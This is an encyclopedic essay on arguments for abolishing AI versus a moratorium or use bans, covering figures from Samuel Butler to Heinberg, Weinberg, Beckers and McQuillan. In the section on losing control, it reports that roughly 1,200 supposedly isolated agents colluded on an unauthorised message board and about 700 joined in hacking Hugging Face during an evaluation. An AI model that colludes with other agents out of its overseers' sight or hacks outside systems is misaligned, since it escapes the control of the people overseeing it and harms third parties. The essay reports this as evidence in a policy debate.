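# Should AI development stop entirely? The case for abolishing AI and how it compares with a moratorium

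## What stopping AI can mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose term for computer systems that do work which otherwise takes human thought, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or writing a program. Calls to stop it are older than the technology. They have multiplied since the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and the people who make them want different things. Some want all AI projects to end permanently. Others would stop only the most powerful systems, and only until somebody can show that they are safe. The press often groups these people together. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide to the debate, uses the label "doomers" for both Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist who has argued for two decades that a powerful enough AI would wipe out humanity, and Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic builds and sells some of the most powerful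 AI there is.

### Models, training and use

*Narrow AI* does one kind of task, such as filtering spam or predicting the structure of a protein. A *general-purpose model* can attempt almost any task a user can put into words. The model behind a chatbot, for example, can draft a lease, find the bug in a program and discuss a divorce. Much of the policy debate concerns only general-purpose models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a review of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, also covers only these models. The two categories can overlap, since a company can build a spam filter on top of a general-purpose model.

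Developers make a model by *training* it. Computers process an enormous amount of text and other data and adjust billions of numbers inside the model, called parameters or *weights*, until its outputs fit the data well. Specialists measure training in *compute*, the number of calculations it takes, and legal limits usually use the same measure. The trained weights are in effect a very large file. Running that file to answer a question is called *use*, and it takes little compute each time.

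A law can target training, use or both. If a law stopped only training, existing models would keep running. Their abilities would also still improve somewhat, because developers have recently made trained models better by letting them use more computing power on each answer.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most companies that build frontier models keep the weights on their own servers and can withdraw a model. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model*, and nobody can recall the copies. Misuse of open-weight models is also harder to prevent and trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the review by Bengio and colleagues.

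Two other terms describe AI that may not exist yet. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. *Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all of them. One feared route from AGI to superintelligence is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI designs and trains its own successors with little or no human direction. There is no agreed test for either AGI or superintelligence, which complicates any attempt to outlaw them.

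As of December 2026, general-purpose models work as *agents*, carrying out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. They often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. Sebastian Raschka estimates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model trails the best public closed ones by about three months. OpenAI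 alone counted 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026).

### Four demands

Four demands regularly pass under the name of "stopping AI".

1. *Abolition.* Development of all AI ends for good, usually together with its use. The writers Heinberg and Weinberg hold this view.
2. *A permanent ban on superhuman AI.* Nobody ever builds AI that is more capable than people across the board, while other AI may continue. The protest group Stop AI campaigns for such a ban.
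3. *A moratorium on frontier development.* Developers halt work on the most capable models for a set time, or until they meet stated conditions. Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, organised the 2023 open letter that asked for six months, as eNCA recounts.
4. *Bans on particular uses.* The technology stays, and the law closes off some applications of it. The European Union takes this course in its AI Act, which forbids, among other things, "social scoring", the rating of people by their behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment.

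The differences show up most clearly in particular cases.

| | A spam filter | Today's chatbots | Training a stronger frontier model | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abolition | ends | end | ends | never |
| Permanent ban on superhuman AI | stays | stay | may go on below the forbidden level | never |
| Moratorium | stays | stay | stops for now | possible later |
| Bans on particular uses | stays | stay, outside the forbidden uses | goes on | possible |

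In practice these positions overlap. A moratorium is effectively a permanent ban if nobody can ever meet its conditions. A permanent ban on superhuman AI probably requires halting some frontier training well below the forbidden level, because developers cannot be sure beforehand what a larger training run will produce. Two people can therefore support the same bill this year even if one hopes for a safe superintelligence later and the other would like to abolish all AI, including spam filters.

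### Butler, Weizenbaum and Joy

Abolition is the oldest form of the idea. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to a Christchurch newspaper under the name Cellarius. The letter applied the reasoning of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published less than four years earlier, to machinery. Butler argued that the watch descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century much as small modern animals descend from larger ancestors. He wrote that people give machines more self-regulating power every day, and that this power will one day do for machines what intellect has done for humanity. Humans will then be to machines what dogs and horses are to humans. Butler expected the machines to be kind masters, since they would still need people to feed, repair and reproduce them.

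He objected to people's dependence on machines, which he thought had already begun, with more people every day spending their lives tending them. His remedy was to destroy "every machine of every sort". He answered the objection that nobody could do this by saying that, if so, the servitude was already complete. The same argument could be made equally well against any technology that people have come to rely on, such as the plough.

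Butler may not have fully meant it. He reworked the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), and in a letter to Darwin on 11 May 1872 he explained that the chapter on machines only showed how a little ingenuity and distortion can defend an absurd proposition.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made a serious case for a much narrower restriction. He wanted to keep computers out of roles that call for respect, understanding and love between people. In 1966 he released ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a user's remarks back into questions. His secretary, who had watched him build it, soon asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* retells the incident and quotes the rule he later drew in his book *Computer Power and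 Human Reason* (1976), that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum’s Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976) says the book is about the immorality of giving computers tasks that only humans ought to do. Weizenbaum also advised against applications with irreversible side effects that nobody can fully foresee, unless they met a pressing need.

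Weizenbaum's case does not depend on computers being unintelligent, though readers have often missed this. John McCarthy, the Stanford researcher who named artificial intelligence, read his book as saying that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) replied that he saw no way to bound the intelligence a computer might reach, but that it would always be alien in some human affairs because a computer does not grow up among people as a child does. McCarthy also could not see what was wrong with machine psychotherapy if it cured the patient. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" people while harming them, and that patients treated by a machine would learn to see themselves as objects. He offered this as a belief and a fear, and no program in 1976 could have tested it properly. He also denied being against technology. He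 belongs in the bottom row of the table above.

Bill Joy came from further inside the industry, as a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. His essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), which *Wired* published in April 2000, singled out genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building machines from single molecules) because their products could copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, a self-copying robot or microbe can spread. Small groups could also build such things from knowledge alone, without the rare materials that nuclear weapons need. Joy expected computers powerful enough for human-level robots by about 2030.

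Joy rejected escape into space because it would leave most people behind, and a defensive shield against rogue nanomachines because the shield itself might get out of control and attack living things. He instead proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain knowledge. His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally, followed by the 1972 and 1993 treaties against biological and chemical weapons.

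The precedent is weaker than Joy suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then secretly ran a large biological weapons programme. Joy himself acknowledged that the new technologies would be hard to inspect. They had huge commercial markets and no clear line between civil and military work, so inspectors would need access on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (May 2000), a reply to Joy, called his thoughts on relinquishment "unrealistic".

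### The common good

Many objections to AI are that it damages the *common good*, meaning the shared conditions that let all members of a society live well, rather than that robots will take over. *The Common Good* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the philosophical term more exactly, as the facilities that members of a community provide for one another because they have a duty to one another to care for certain interests they share. Roads, courts, public schools, clean air and freedom of speech are standard examples.

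The common-good tradition gives priority to the ties between people. A classical utilitarian instead asks which action produces the greatest sum of pleasure over pain, and counts those ties only so far as they affect that sum. If every judge and legislator in a country did the job well but purely for the salary, total welfare might be high. Philosophers in the common-good tradition would still say that something had gone wrong, because none of those officials would care about the rule of law or the fellow citizens it protects.

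A defender of AI cannot answer a common-good objection just by counting satisfied users, because a billion people may each save an hour a week while the schools and public debate they share get worse. But the common good could also be a reason to keep AI, for example if it brought decent medical advice to people who have no doctor.

Catholic social teaching has its own version of the common good, which the Holy See's *Catechism of the Catholic Church* defines as the sum of the social conditions that allow people, as groups or individuals, to reach their fulfilment more fully and easily. It requires respect for each person's rights, the peace and security of a just order, and the well-being and development of the group, which includes access to food, health, work, education and "suitable information". While the civic idea concerns what fellow citizens owe one another, the Catechism extends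 the common good to the whole human family and calls for an organisation of nations to serve it. It also ranks persons above things, so a Catholic critic can ask whether a machine serves the people who work with it, even where output rises.

### The precautionary principle

Nobody can yet prove whether AI will cause a catastrophe. People who want to stop it anyway often appeal to the *precautionary principle*, the rule that a serious possible harm justifies restraint before anyone has proved it will happen. The principle emerged in German law in the 1970s and spread through environmental treaties, but it still has no universally accepted definition (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2015).

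The wording of the precautionary principle makes a large difference. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments agreed that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". This rules out one excuse for inaction but doesn't require a ban. In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists met at the Wingspread conference in the United States and went further, saying that precautionary measures should be taken and that the proponent of an activity must bear the burden of proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* treats the two as the standard weak and strong forms. Under the Rio wording, a government could meet its duty with safety tests for new models. Under the Wingspread wording, AI companies would have to make the case for their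 product even if the public had not made a case against it.

Philosophers have tried to turn the slogan into a rule for decisions. One candidate is *maximin*: choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a cautious option yields 7 if things go well and 6 if they go badly, while a bold one yields 15 or 5. Maximin picks the cautious option, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. That looks absurd if the bad case is very unlikely. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore confines maximin to cases that meet four conditions:

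- nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes;
- the people deciding care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options could end in something unacceptable;
- the threat is realistic.

Extinction is plainly unacceptable, and estimates of its probability differ so widely that the condition about probabilities also seems easy to meet. The dispute over AI is mostly about the other two conditions, because sceptics doubt that the threat is realistic and people who hope for new medicines care a great deal about the gains.

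Critics also complain that the principle can paralyse whoever applies it. If building AI might cause grave harm, and giving it up might too, for instance by leaving illnesses uncured, then a strict reading forbids both. Proponents reply with narrower versions, such as a duty to take reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats. To be reasonable, the measures must be proportionate to the threat and worth what we give up for them. Such a version avoids the paralysis, but it cannot support a ban on AI until somebody has worked out what people would lose under the ban.

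## The case for abolishing all AI

The two fullest statements of the case for abolition come from Richard Heinberg, an American writer known for his books on fossil fuels and the limits to growth, and Bill Weinberg, an American journalist who hosts the podcast CounterVortex. Neither worked in AI. Both cared at least as much about what AI does to nature and society as about whether it might kill everyone, so their case differs from the one AI researchers usually make.

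### Heinberg's accelerator

In June 2023, Heinberg set out his main idea in an article for the news site Common Dreams, *If You're Driving Off a Cliff, Do You Need a Faster Car?* He described AI as the latest in a line of "accelerators", inventions that let people do more of what they were already doing. Earlier ones included money, metal weapons and writing. Fossil fuels were the most powerful, since world population and energy use per person each grew about eightfold in two centuries. Heinberg thought humanity was already too big for the planet, so a technology that makes business more efficient would bring disaster closer and leave less time to avoid it.

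Heinberg argued that greater efficiency may not help the environment because of the *Jevons paradox*: when energy gets cheaper to produce, people find more uses for it and may consume more in total. Suppose AI cuts the energy needed to make a product by 20%. Total energy use falls only if people buy less than 25% more of it. That varies by product, so Heinberg needs evidence about particular markets in addition to the paradox.

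He also complained that AI has no wisdom, by which he meant recognizing limits and holding values that put the common good first. But he didn't yet clearly ask for a ban. He reported Yudkowsky's call for a shutdown and concluded that people would have to recover their own wisdom faster than machines gained power.

By March 2024 he wanted a total ban. In an essay that The Observatory carries as *The Case Against Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that people were handing control of finance, warfare, medicine and agriculture to algorithms with no moral capacity. He said AI was already helping to design microbes and might set off a financial crisis. He traced such dangers to the technology's hidden workings and its "self-evolution", and denied that they were "easily fixable bugs". He proposed a global treaty that would identify the key technical elements of AI and ban research on them everywhere,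 which he admitted would be an enormous hurdle. He also hoped that limiting AI might give people the courage to limit fossil fuels.

The website Resilience republished the essay on 12 October 2026 as *Why artificial intelligence must be stopped now*. Heinberg had died on 19 July, as his colleague Asher Miller wrote in *Devastating News* (2026), so the essay reflected his view as of 2024.

Heinberg (2025) gave a simpler version of his case for a ban in *AI Utopia, AI Apocalypse, and AI Reality*. He argued that AI gives humans more power, and that they already have far too much power over the rest of nature. He conceded that AI has real benefits, since a friend had used it to improve a book proposal and his doctor had used it at his last checkup. He also now doubted that AI would destroy civilisation. He expected AI to deteriorate as future models trained on more and more text written by earlier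 models, a problem known as *model collapse*.

That forecast has held up poorly. Seventeen months later, Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. The forecast is also hard to reconcile with the 2024 essay, which warned that AI was about to outrun human control. The complaint about power doesn't depend on either forecast, and it is the part of Heinberg's case that holds up best.

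### Weinberg's weapon

Weinberg, in *AI: The Case for Abolition* (June 2026), objects to AI on ecological, epistemological and eschatological grounds. His ecological objection is to the water, electricity and minerals that AI consumes and the electronic waste it leaves. He cites a United Nations University study that attributes more than 80% of the industry's energy demand to everyday use of finished models. If that is right, halting only training would leave most of the damage in place, which gives him a reason to want use to end too.

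Weinberg's epistemological argument is about AI tools that produce enormous amounts of what critics call "slop", cheap content that nobody has checked. He fears that people will stop caring whether anything is true, and he quotes the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who thought the ideal subjects of a totalitarian regime were people who could no longer tell fact from fiction. He also says that propaganda on social media has helped inflame genocide against the Rohingya in Burma and in Tigray, Ethiopia. Social media companies choose what people see with recommendation algorithms, which are narrow AI, so these examples give abolitionists a reason to look beyond the newest models. They are not evidence against chatbots, because the massacres began before ChatGPT existed.

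The eschatological ground concerns humanity's final fate. Weinberg fears replacement as well as death. He expects brain implants, such as those from Elon Musk's Neuralink, to let corporations control thoughts directly, which would leave a "conditioned post-humanity" without autonomy or reason. In a later podcast, *AI: the case for abolition II*, he added the more familiar fear that AI will turn on its makers. The implants are a weak argument against AI, because a government could ban devices that influence thought without restricting AI.

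In a May 2026 encyclical, Pope Leo XIV asked for AI to be "disarmed". Weinberg replied that nobody can disarm something that is "by its very nature a weapon". He calls AI, like nuclear weapons, *sui generis*, or in a class of its own, and says the only legitimate demand about either is total elimination. He takes the Latin phrase from C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man* (1943). Lewis used it for the last step in explaining morality away as a product of nature, not for a technology.

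The nuclear comparison helps Weinberg less than he thinks. His precedent is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which expressly leaves its members free to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Lawmakers who copied it would ban some AI and keep the rest. Weinberg could answer that a reactor and a bomb are separate objects, while the same chatbot can tutor a child and write propaganda. That is a good answer for general-purpose models, but it doesn't justify banning a program that only forecasts rain.

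Weinberg also argues that even if AI is not certain to dominate humanity, the risk is too great to accept, whatever good AI might do. This is close to maximin, which Gardiner would allow only where people care little about the gains they give up. Weinberg seems to care little about AI's benefits, but a patient hoping for a new drug probably cares a great deal.

### The argument in steps

Neither man wrote his argument out formally. Put together, their essays give roughly this:

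1. AI speeds up whatever people apply it to.
2. The main current trends in nature and society are harmful.
3. So AI makes those trends worse.
4. The harms belong to the nature of the technology, and engineers cannot fix them as they would fix faults.
5. If people wait, they will lose the control they would need to stop AI.
6. Partial rules will not hold.
7. So development and use of all AI must stop now.

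Heinberg makes the accelerator argument in the first three steps. He and Weinberg both argue for the rest, though Heinberg puts more weight on speed and Weinberg on domination.

### Speeding up both harm and repair

Unlike a car, a society moves in many directions at once, so if AI speeds up whatever people apply it to, it also speeds up remedies. Heinberg acknowledged this in the 2023 article, where he listed the benefits that had kept Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, from signing the open letter for a six-month pause: possible cures for cancer, better renewable energy, more accurate weather forecasts and a better understanding of climate change. The third step therefore needs a claim about AI's net effect, which Heinberg never estimated.

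His argument could work, however, even if AI sped up harm and repair equally. Suppose industry does 10 units of damage a year and people repair 6, so the total damage grows by 4 a year. If AI doubles both rates, the total grows by 8 a year, because harm was already ahead of repair. For AI to improve matters while doubling the damage, it would have to speed up repair by a factor of about 2.7 or more. This challenges the claim that AI's good uses cancel out its bad ones, at least for problems that are currently getting worse.

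By the same reasoning, AI helps wherever repair is outpacing damage. The share of children who die before age five has more than halved since 1990, and a technology that sped up everything in medicine evenly would presumably save more of them. The argument therefore depends heavily on its second step, that the main trends are harmful. Heinberg answered that the good trends depend on an unsustainable use of resources. He thought fossil fuels had made the last century's successes possible, and that the resulting harm was only starting to appear. On this view, if the soil and the climate fail, the gains in health will be lost too.

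An acceleration whose total effect looks neutral could still do lasting damage before anyone responded. Later repairs can't bring back an extinct species, and parliaments don't deliberate faster when factories speed up.

Heinberg's deepest reply is that human power is the problem itself. He doubted that using it more intelligently would help, because "we're already too smart for our own good". *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), a scholarly paper, argues along similar lines that general intelligence has historically created threats to survival, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, faster than it has developed the means to contain them, and that an artificial general intelligence would face the same problem. The evidence is thin because it comes from a single species, which has not gone extinct. The paper is also about AGI, so it gives no reason to abolish narrow AI such as weather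 models.

Heinberg's version does apply to weather models, but it also applies to vaccines, tractors and most of engineering. He accepted much of that. He wanted to reduce population and consumption, and opposing AI was one part of that programme. His argument gives a reason to abolish AI only to readers who share those aims.

### Whether AI evolves by itself

Heinberg wrote in the 2024 essay that AI "self-evolves through machine learning", outpacing Moore's Law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This is a poor description of how developers trained models then. During training, a program automatically adjusts a language model's weights in small steps so that the model gets better at predicting the next word of a text. But people choose the data, the model's design, the measure of error and when to stop. The weights then usually stay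 fixed, even while a chatbot is talking with users, until the developer trains the model again.

Heinberg's complaint that AI is a "black box" has some basis, at least for large neural networks. Nobody writes a model's abilities by hand, and developers often discover what a model can do only after training it and cannot fully read its workings from the weights. But some narrow AI is fully readable, such as a short list of yes-or-no questions that a program has learned for sorting loan applications.

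The term "self-evolving" has also become more accurate since 2024, now that AI writes most of the leading laboratories' code. Weinberg emphasises a statement of 4 June 2026 in which Anthropic warned that AI systems appear to be approaching recursive self-improvement. An abolitionist can fairly say that Heinberg was early rather than wrong. But the trend is in frontier systems. A spam filter that learns from new mail gets better at recognising spam but doesn't design other spam filters.

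AI's harms may be fixable even where AI is opaque and changes fast. Engineers make opaque systems safer by testing them, much as doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. The best abolitionist reply is that testing works when the system stays the same and the tester gets another try, and neither condition holds if each model is new and a failure could be irreversible. That is a serious argument about superintelligence, but many of the social harms on Heinberg's list, such as job losses and deepfakes, arrive gradually enough for people to respond.

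### Losing control by waiting

Governments usually regulate a new technology only after seeing what it does. Heinberg thought this approach would be fatal with AI, because by the time the harm was clear people would "no longer be in charge". A standard objection is that people will have many chances to step in along the way. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls this the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument".

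Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026), an article by Kirsten Stade for a group that campaigns for a steady-state economy, recalls how a swarm of AI agents colluded in a hack during an evaluation. The independent evaluator METR investigated the hack, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined in hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. This is strong evidence that developers do not reliably control their agents, but not that they have lost control permanently, since people discovered the hack and investigated it. An abolitionist would reply that such checks are useless if nobody acts on them, and that companies kept building AI.

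Heinberg also thought people could lose control of AI without any machines rebelling. In 2025 he predicted that society would become "systemically dependent" on it. As more offices, hospitals and armies reorganise themselves around AI each year, it becomes harder to stop. Butler made the same argument about machines in 1863. The mechanism is hard to dispute, and it applies to narrow AI as well as to chatbots. But it shows only that stopping will be harder later, so anyone arguing for abolition must still show that stopping is worthwhile.

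### Partial rules

Heinberg objected to partial rules mainly because research moves much faster than oversight, while Weinberg's objection is more political. In a note to one podcast episode, Weinberg calls effective regulation of AI an "illusion". He thinks that when the United Nations asks for a "responsible" industry, it lends respectability to something that ought not to exist. He sees President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 as a partnership between the industry and the police state, since it encourages companies to share their models' hacking abilities with the government without restraining them. He is interested in new regulation chiefly as a catalyst for a movement that would go further.

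This argument can easily backfire, because a total ban is also a rule, and a far more demanding one. If governments are too slow or too compromised to enforce limits on facial recognition, they seem unlikely to succeed in shutting down every AI project on Earth. The abolitionist's best answer is that partial rules leave a rich industry in place to lobby against them, and invite endless argument over what counts as an exception. A total ban would remove that industry, which might make the ban more stable once it existed but no easier to bring about.

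Another common objection is that a country that stops developing AI will fall behind China. Weinberg replies in *AI: geopolitics or abolition?* by taking a position of "Neither East Nor West" and rejecting the rivalry as a trick states use to divide and rule their peoples. This may persuade activists in several countries to work together, but it offers no guidance to a government whose rival continues.

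Not everyone who shares Heinberg's ecological premises reaches his conclusion. The group behind Stade's article proposes a Limits to AI Act, which would put legal bounds on AI. If the problem is that AI uses too much energy and water, capping that use addresses it directly.

### From the strongest systems to all of them

The largest gap in the argument is between the risk of losing control of the most powerful AI and the conclusion that every kind should be banned. Heinberg tried to close it by citing Yudkowsky, who he said had advised a total ban in his March 2023 article for *Time*. That was a mistake, though an understandable one, because Yudkowsky did write "Shut it all down". The forum post *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* quotes passages from the article in which he asked for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with a falling limit on compute. Nothing in those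 passages would restrict small systems such as spam filters. He even considered an exception to the halt for AI trained solely to solve problems in biology, though he would have dropped it at the first complication.

Others who take extinction seriously also stop short of abolition. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), a collection of expert essays, one contributor thinks human extinction could be more likely than not and asks for an international ban on "more powerful AI systems". The American and British bills that Perrigo (2026) describes in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* target only superintelligence. Even if the fear of losing control is well founded, an abolitionist needs some further reason to include narrow AI.

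One reason to abolish all AI is that narrow and general systems share chips, mathematical methods and researchers, so a ban that spared narrow AI would preserve the skills needed to build general systems. Heinberg's treaty would follow this logic by banning AI's key technical elements. The argument is fairly convincing for large clusters of specialised chips, but unconvincing for a simple spam filter, which can run on a laptop and uses statistics from the eighteenth century.

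Other abolitionists object to narrow systems themselves. Denise Utochkin was a researcher at the University of Copenhagen who studied how AI might help diagnose type 2 diabetes. According to *Why We Must Abolish A.I* (Donald, 2026), Utochkin concluded that the only way to work with fair algorithms was not to use them at all, started a campaign to abolish AI and lost the job because of it. The case is striking because defenders of AI usually cite medical diagnosis as their example.

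A mathematical result lends some support to Utochkin's conclusion. In 2016 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that when a condition is more common in one group than in another, no imperfect risk score can meet three reasonable standards of fairness at once: a given score means the same risk in both groups, healthy people have the same average score in both, and so do sick people. But the theorem applies to any scoring of risk, including a doctor's, so it is no more a reason to abolish diabetes algorithms than to abolish diabetes doctors.

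*Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) makes a more careful argument about facial recognition. It calls the harm "ontological" because the system, simply by operating, replaces a person's face with data that then stand in for the person. A more accurate system would do this more effectively, so the paper argues for refusing the technology. It suggests alternatives, such as credentials that people hold themselves, or rights and services that don't depend on a body scan. The paper's argument is the best version of the claim that AI is harmful by nature, because it identifies exactly which operation does the harm. That operation is specific to systems that classify people, so the argument doesn't cover other kinds of AI.

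Weinberg also objects to surveillance cameras and the "brain decoders" that he says police now use, and he finds the authorities' use of AI about as frightening as criminals' use of it. Together, these reasons cover a lot of narrow AI, since they apply to any system that sorts or watches people or runs on the same large machines as frontier models. They don't cover such things as rain forecasts, small spam filters and programs that check welds. An abolitionist's only argument against those is Heinberg's broadest claim, that humans should not have more power of any kind.

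### Beckers and machines that suffer

Around 2018, Sander Beckers, a philosopher then at Utrecht University, argued for a ban for reasons unrelated to ecology or extinction. *AAAI: an Argument Against Artificial Intelligence* addresses people who already believe that AI could become superintelligent and that it could suffer. Beckers considers both beliefs controversial and defends neither. He claims that anyone who holds both, and who thinks that more well-being is better than less, must oppose the creation of conscious AI.

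He begins with an assumption made by people who expect superintelligence, that a machine can have a human mental property to a degree far beyond the human range. Suffering comes in degrees too, so unless someone can explain why only intelligence should scale up this way, a machine could *supersuffer*, or suffer far more than any human can. Suffering also adds up across copies, so two identical minds in agony suffer twice as much as one, even though together they are hardly cleverer.

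In one of Beckers's examples, borrowed from the television series *Black Mirror*, visitors to an attraction pay to electrocute a conscious hologram of a murderer, and each takes home a keychain in which another copy experiences the execution forever. A law could forbid such an attraction, but it could not rule out accidents, such as a bug that makes billions of copies suffer before anybody notices. Beckers also imagines an AI whose makers taught it empathy by having it feel whatever suffering it observes. If it consulted all of recorded human history for each decision, and made a million decisions a second, it would feel all the suffering in that history a million times every second.

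Beckers then considers three excuses for running the risk. One is that anything people do might eventually lead to extreme suffering. For example, a cure for cancer could save a future dictator. He replies that only human extinction could rule out such human suffering, whereas people can prevent AI suffering with certainty by never building AI.

The next objection is that a conscious AI might just as easily feel extreme pleasure. Beckers replies that causing suffering is worse than causing an equal amount of pleasure is good. Nearly everyone would think it wrong to press a button that had an even chance of breaking a stranger's leg or healing one. The strength of this argument depends on the odds. If suffering counts three times as heavily as pleasure, a machine more than three times as likely to feel bliss as agony would still be worth building. Beckers could resist this conclusion because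 he holds that the imbalance grows with intensity, and he cites the view that no amount of pleasure can make up for certain pains.

Beckers rejects the last excuse, that AI will benefit humanity, arguing that an AI's pain should count as much as a human's, that supersuffering would far outweigh any benefit, and that nobody has shown that people need AI to flourish.

The argument is valid enough to trouble its intended audience, but it has two weak points. First, Beckers gives no probability for supersuffering and relies on its size alone. Such reasoning can justify almost anything, since someone else can imagine an equally large disaster that only AI could avert. Second, he assumes that no conscious AI will exist unless someone tries to create one, yet he quotes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's warning that machines may begin to suffer before their creators know it. If a company could create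 a suffering machine by accident, people would have to avoid building anything that might be conscious. There is no agreed test for consciousness, so that could include large general-purpose models.

Later work has not settled the dispute. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) considers a company that runs Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain, and is pessimistic about finding any morally acceptable way to develop AI through such emulations. For example, the company might save backups of Emma to avoid wrongfully destroying her, but this risks wrongfully creating many more of her. The paper also mentions an opposing view from the philosopher Steve Petersen. He imagines a "Person-o-matic", a machine that makes artificial people to order, and argues that using it is permissible if those people want above all to serve us.

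Beckers himself concludes that humanity should not attempt to create a conscious AI, but he would withdraw that conclusion if somebody found a method that was certain to avoid supersuffering. His proposal is therefore a moratorium on one kind of AI. It does not cover spam filters, and it does not cover chatbots unless there is reason to think they can feel.

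## Whether the harm lies in the technology or in who controls it

Heinberg and Weinberg both argued that AI is harmful by nature, so changing its owner or purpose could not make it safe. Many people accept most of the harms they list but blame the companies and governments that use the technology. Stopping makes sense if the harm comes from the technology itself, because a public laboratory would then do roughly as much damage as a private one. But if the owners are to blame, a ban would remove the benefits of AI and leave them free to do the same harm with other tools.

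### Sorting, opacity and exclusion

Dan McQuillan, a lecturer in critical AI at Goldsmiths, University of London, has made the most developed case that AI and its politics are inseparable. His book *Resisting AI* (2022) is mainly about systems that classify people. He explains how he thinks such systems do harm in *Deep Learning and Human Disposability* (2022), an article adapted from the book.

The process starts with statistical sorting. Suppose a welfare office trains a model to find false claims, using old files that staff have marked as correct or false. The model scores each new claim by how closely it resembles the false ones, and claims above a threshold go to an investigator. A claimant's own circumstances now matter less than how closely her claim resembles other people's false claims. McQuillan thinks this suits governments that are cutting budgets, because they need a reason to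 turn people away and can use the ranking as one.

A person with a bad score usually can't find out what counted against her, and often the official can't either. McQuillan's clearest example is NarxCare, an American system that rates patients on their risk of misusing opioids. Vets prescribe opioids for sick dogs in the owner's name, and the system counted those prescriptions against the owner. Hospitals and doctors have refused painkillers to people with serious conditions such as endometriosis because of their scores. Many states require doctors to consult databases of this kind, so a doctor who distrusts a score takes a professional risk by ignoring it.

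The process ends in exclusion without appeal. McQuillan calls this a "state of exception", a term from legal theory for the suspension of ordinary law in an emergency. Someone who crosses a statistical threshold can lose a flight, a rented room or a benefit without a court hearing. McQuillan's model is the no-fly list, which bars people from planes for reasons they cannot learn or challenge.

Exclusion can do serious harm even when the model is fairly accurate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 claimants are cheating, and a model flags 90% of the cheats and 5% of the honest claimants. It will flag 90 cheats and 495 honest claimants, so about 85% of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. For them, a flag is a nuisance if it leads to a phone call but a disaster if it stops their payments. The office decides which of these happens, and the model's scores are the same either way. McQuillan would probably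 answer that offices buy such models because they can't afford the phone calls.

McQuillan also draws examples from policing. ShotSpotter uses street microphones and software to detect sounds resembling gunshots. An analyst then decides whether to send officers, who arrive expecting someone armed. McQuillan connects these tense encounters with the death of Adam Toledo, a 13-year-old whom a Chicago police officer shot while the boy was complying with instructions.

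Software that forecasts where crimes will happen can distort the records it relies on. Two districts might have equal crime, but police have recorded 60 offences in the first and 40 in the second because they patrolled the first more heavily. A program that sends every patrol to the district with more records will always choose the first. Officers will record more offences there, and the gap will keep growing. Danielle Ensign and colleagues proved a version of this in 2018. They also found a correction, which gives less weight to offences that police discover in places where the program sent them. So police can use the software without this particular harm if they choose to apply the correction.

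A deeper problem with McQuillan's argument is that he defines AI as a "layered arrangement of technologies, institutions, and ideologies". This makes AI inseparable from institutions by definition, so the claim that they can't be separated shows little about what a hospital or a village could do with the same mathematics. Several of his examples also involved no AI. During the first wave of Covid-19, British guidelines classed people with autism or learning disabilities as "frail", which lowered their priority for ventilators, and some doctors sent blanket do-not-resuscitate notices to disabled people. McQuillan sees these as a preview of what AI will do on a larger scale, but they could equally be evidence that the cruelty comes from something other than AI.

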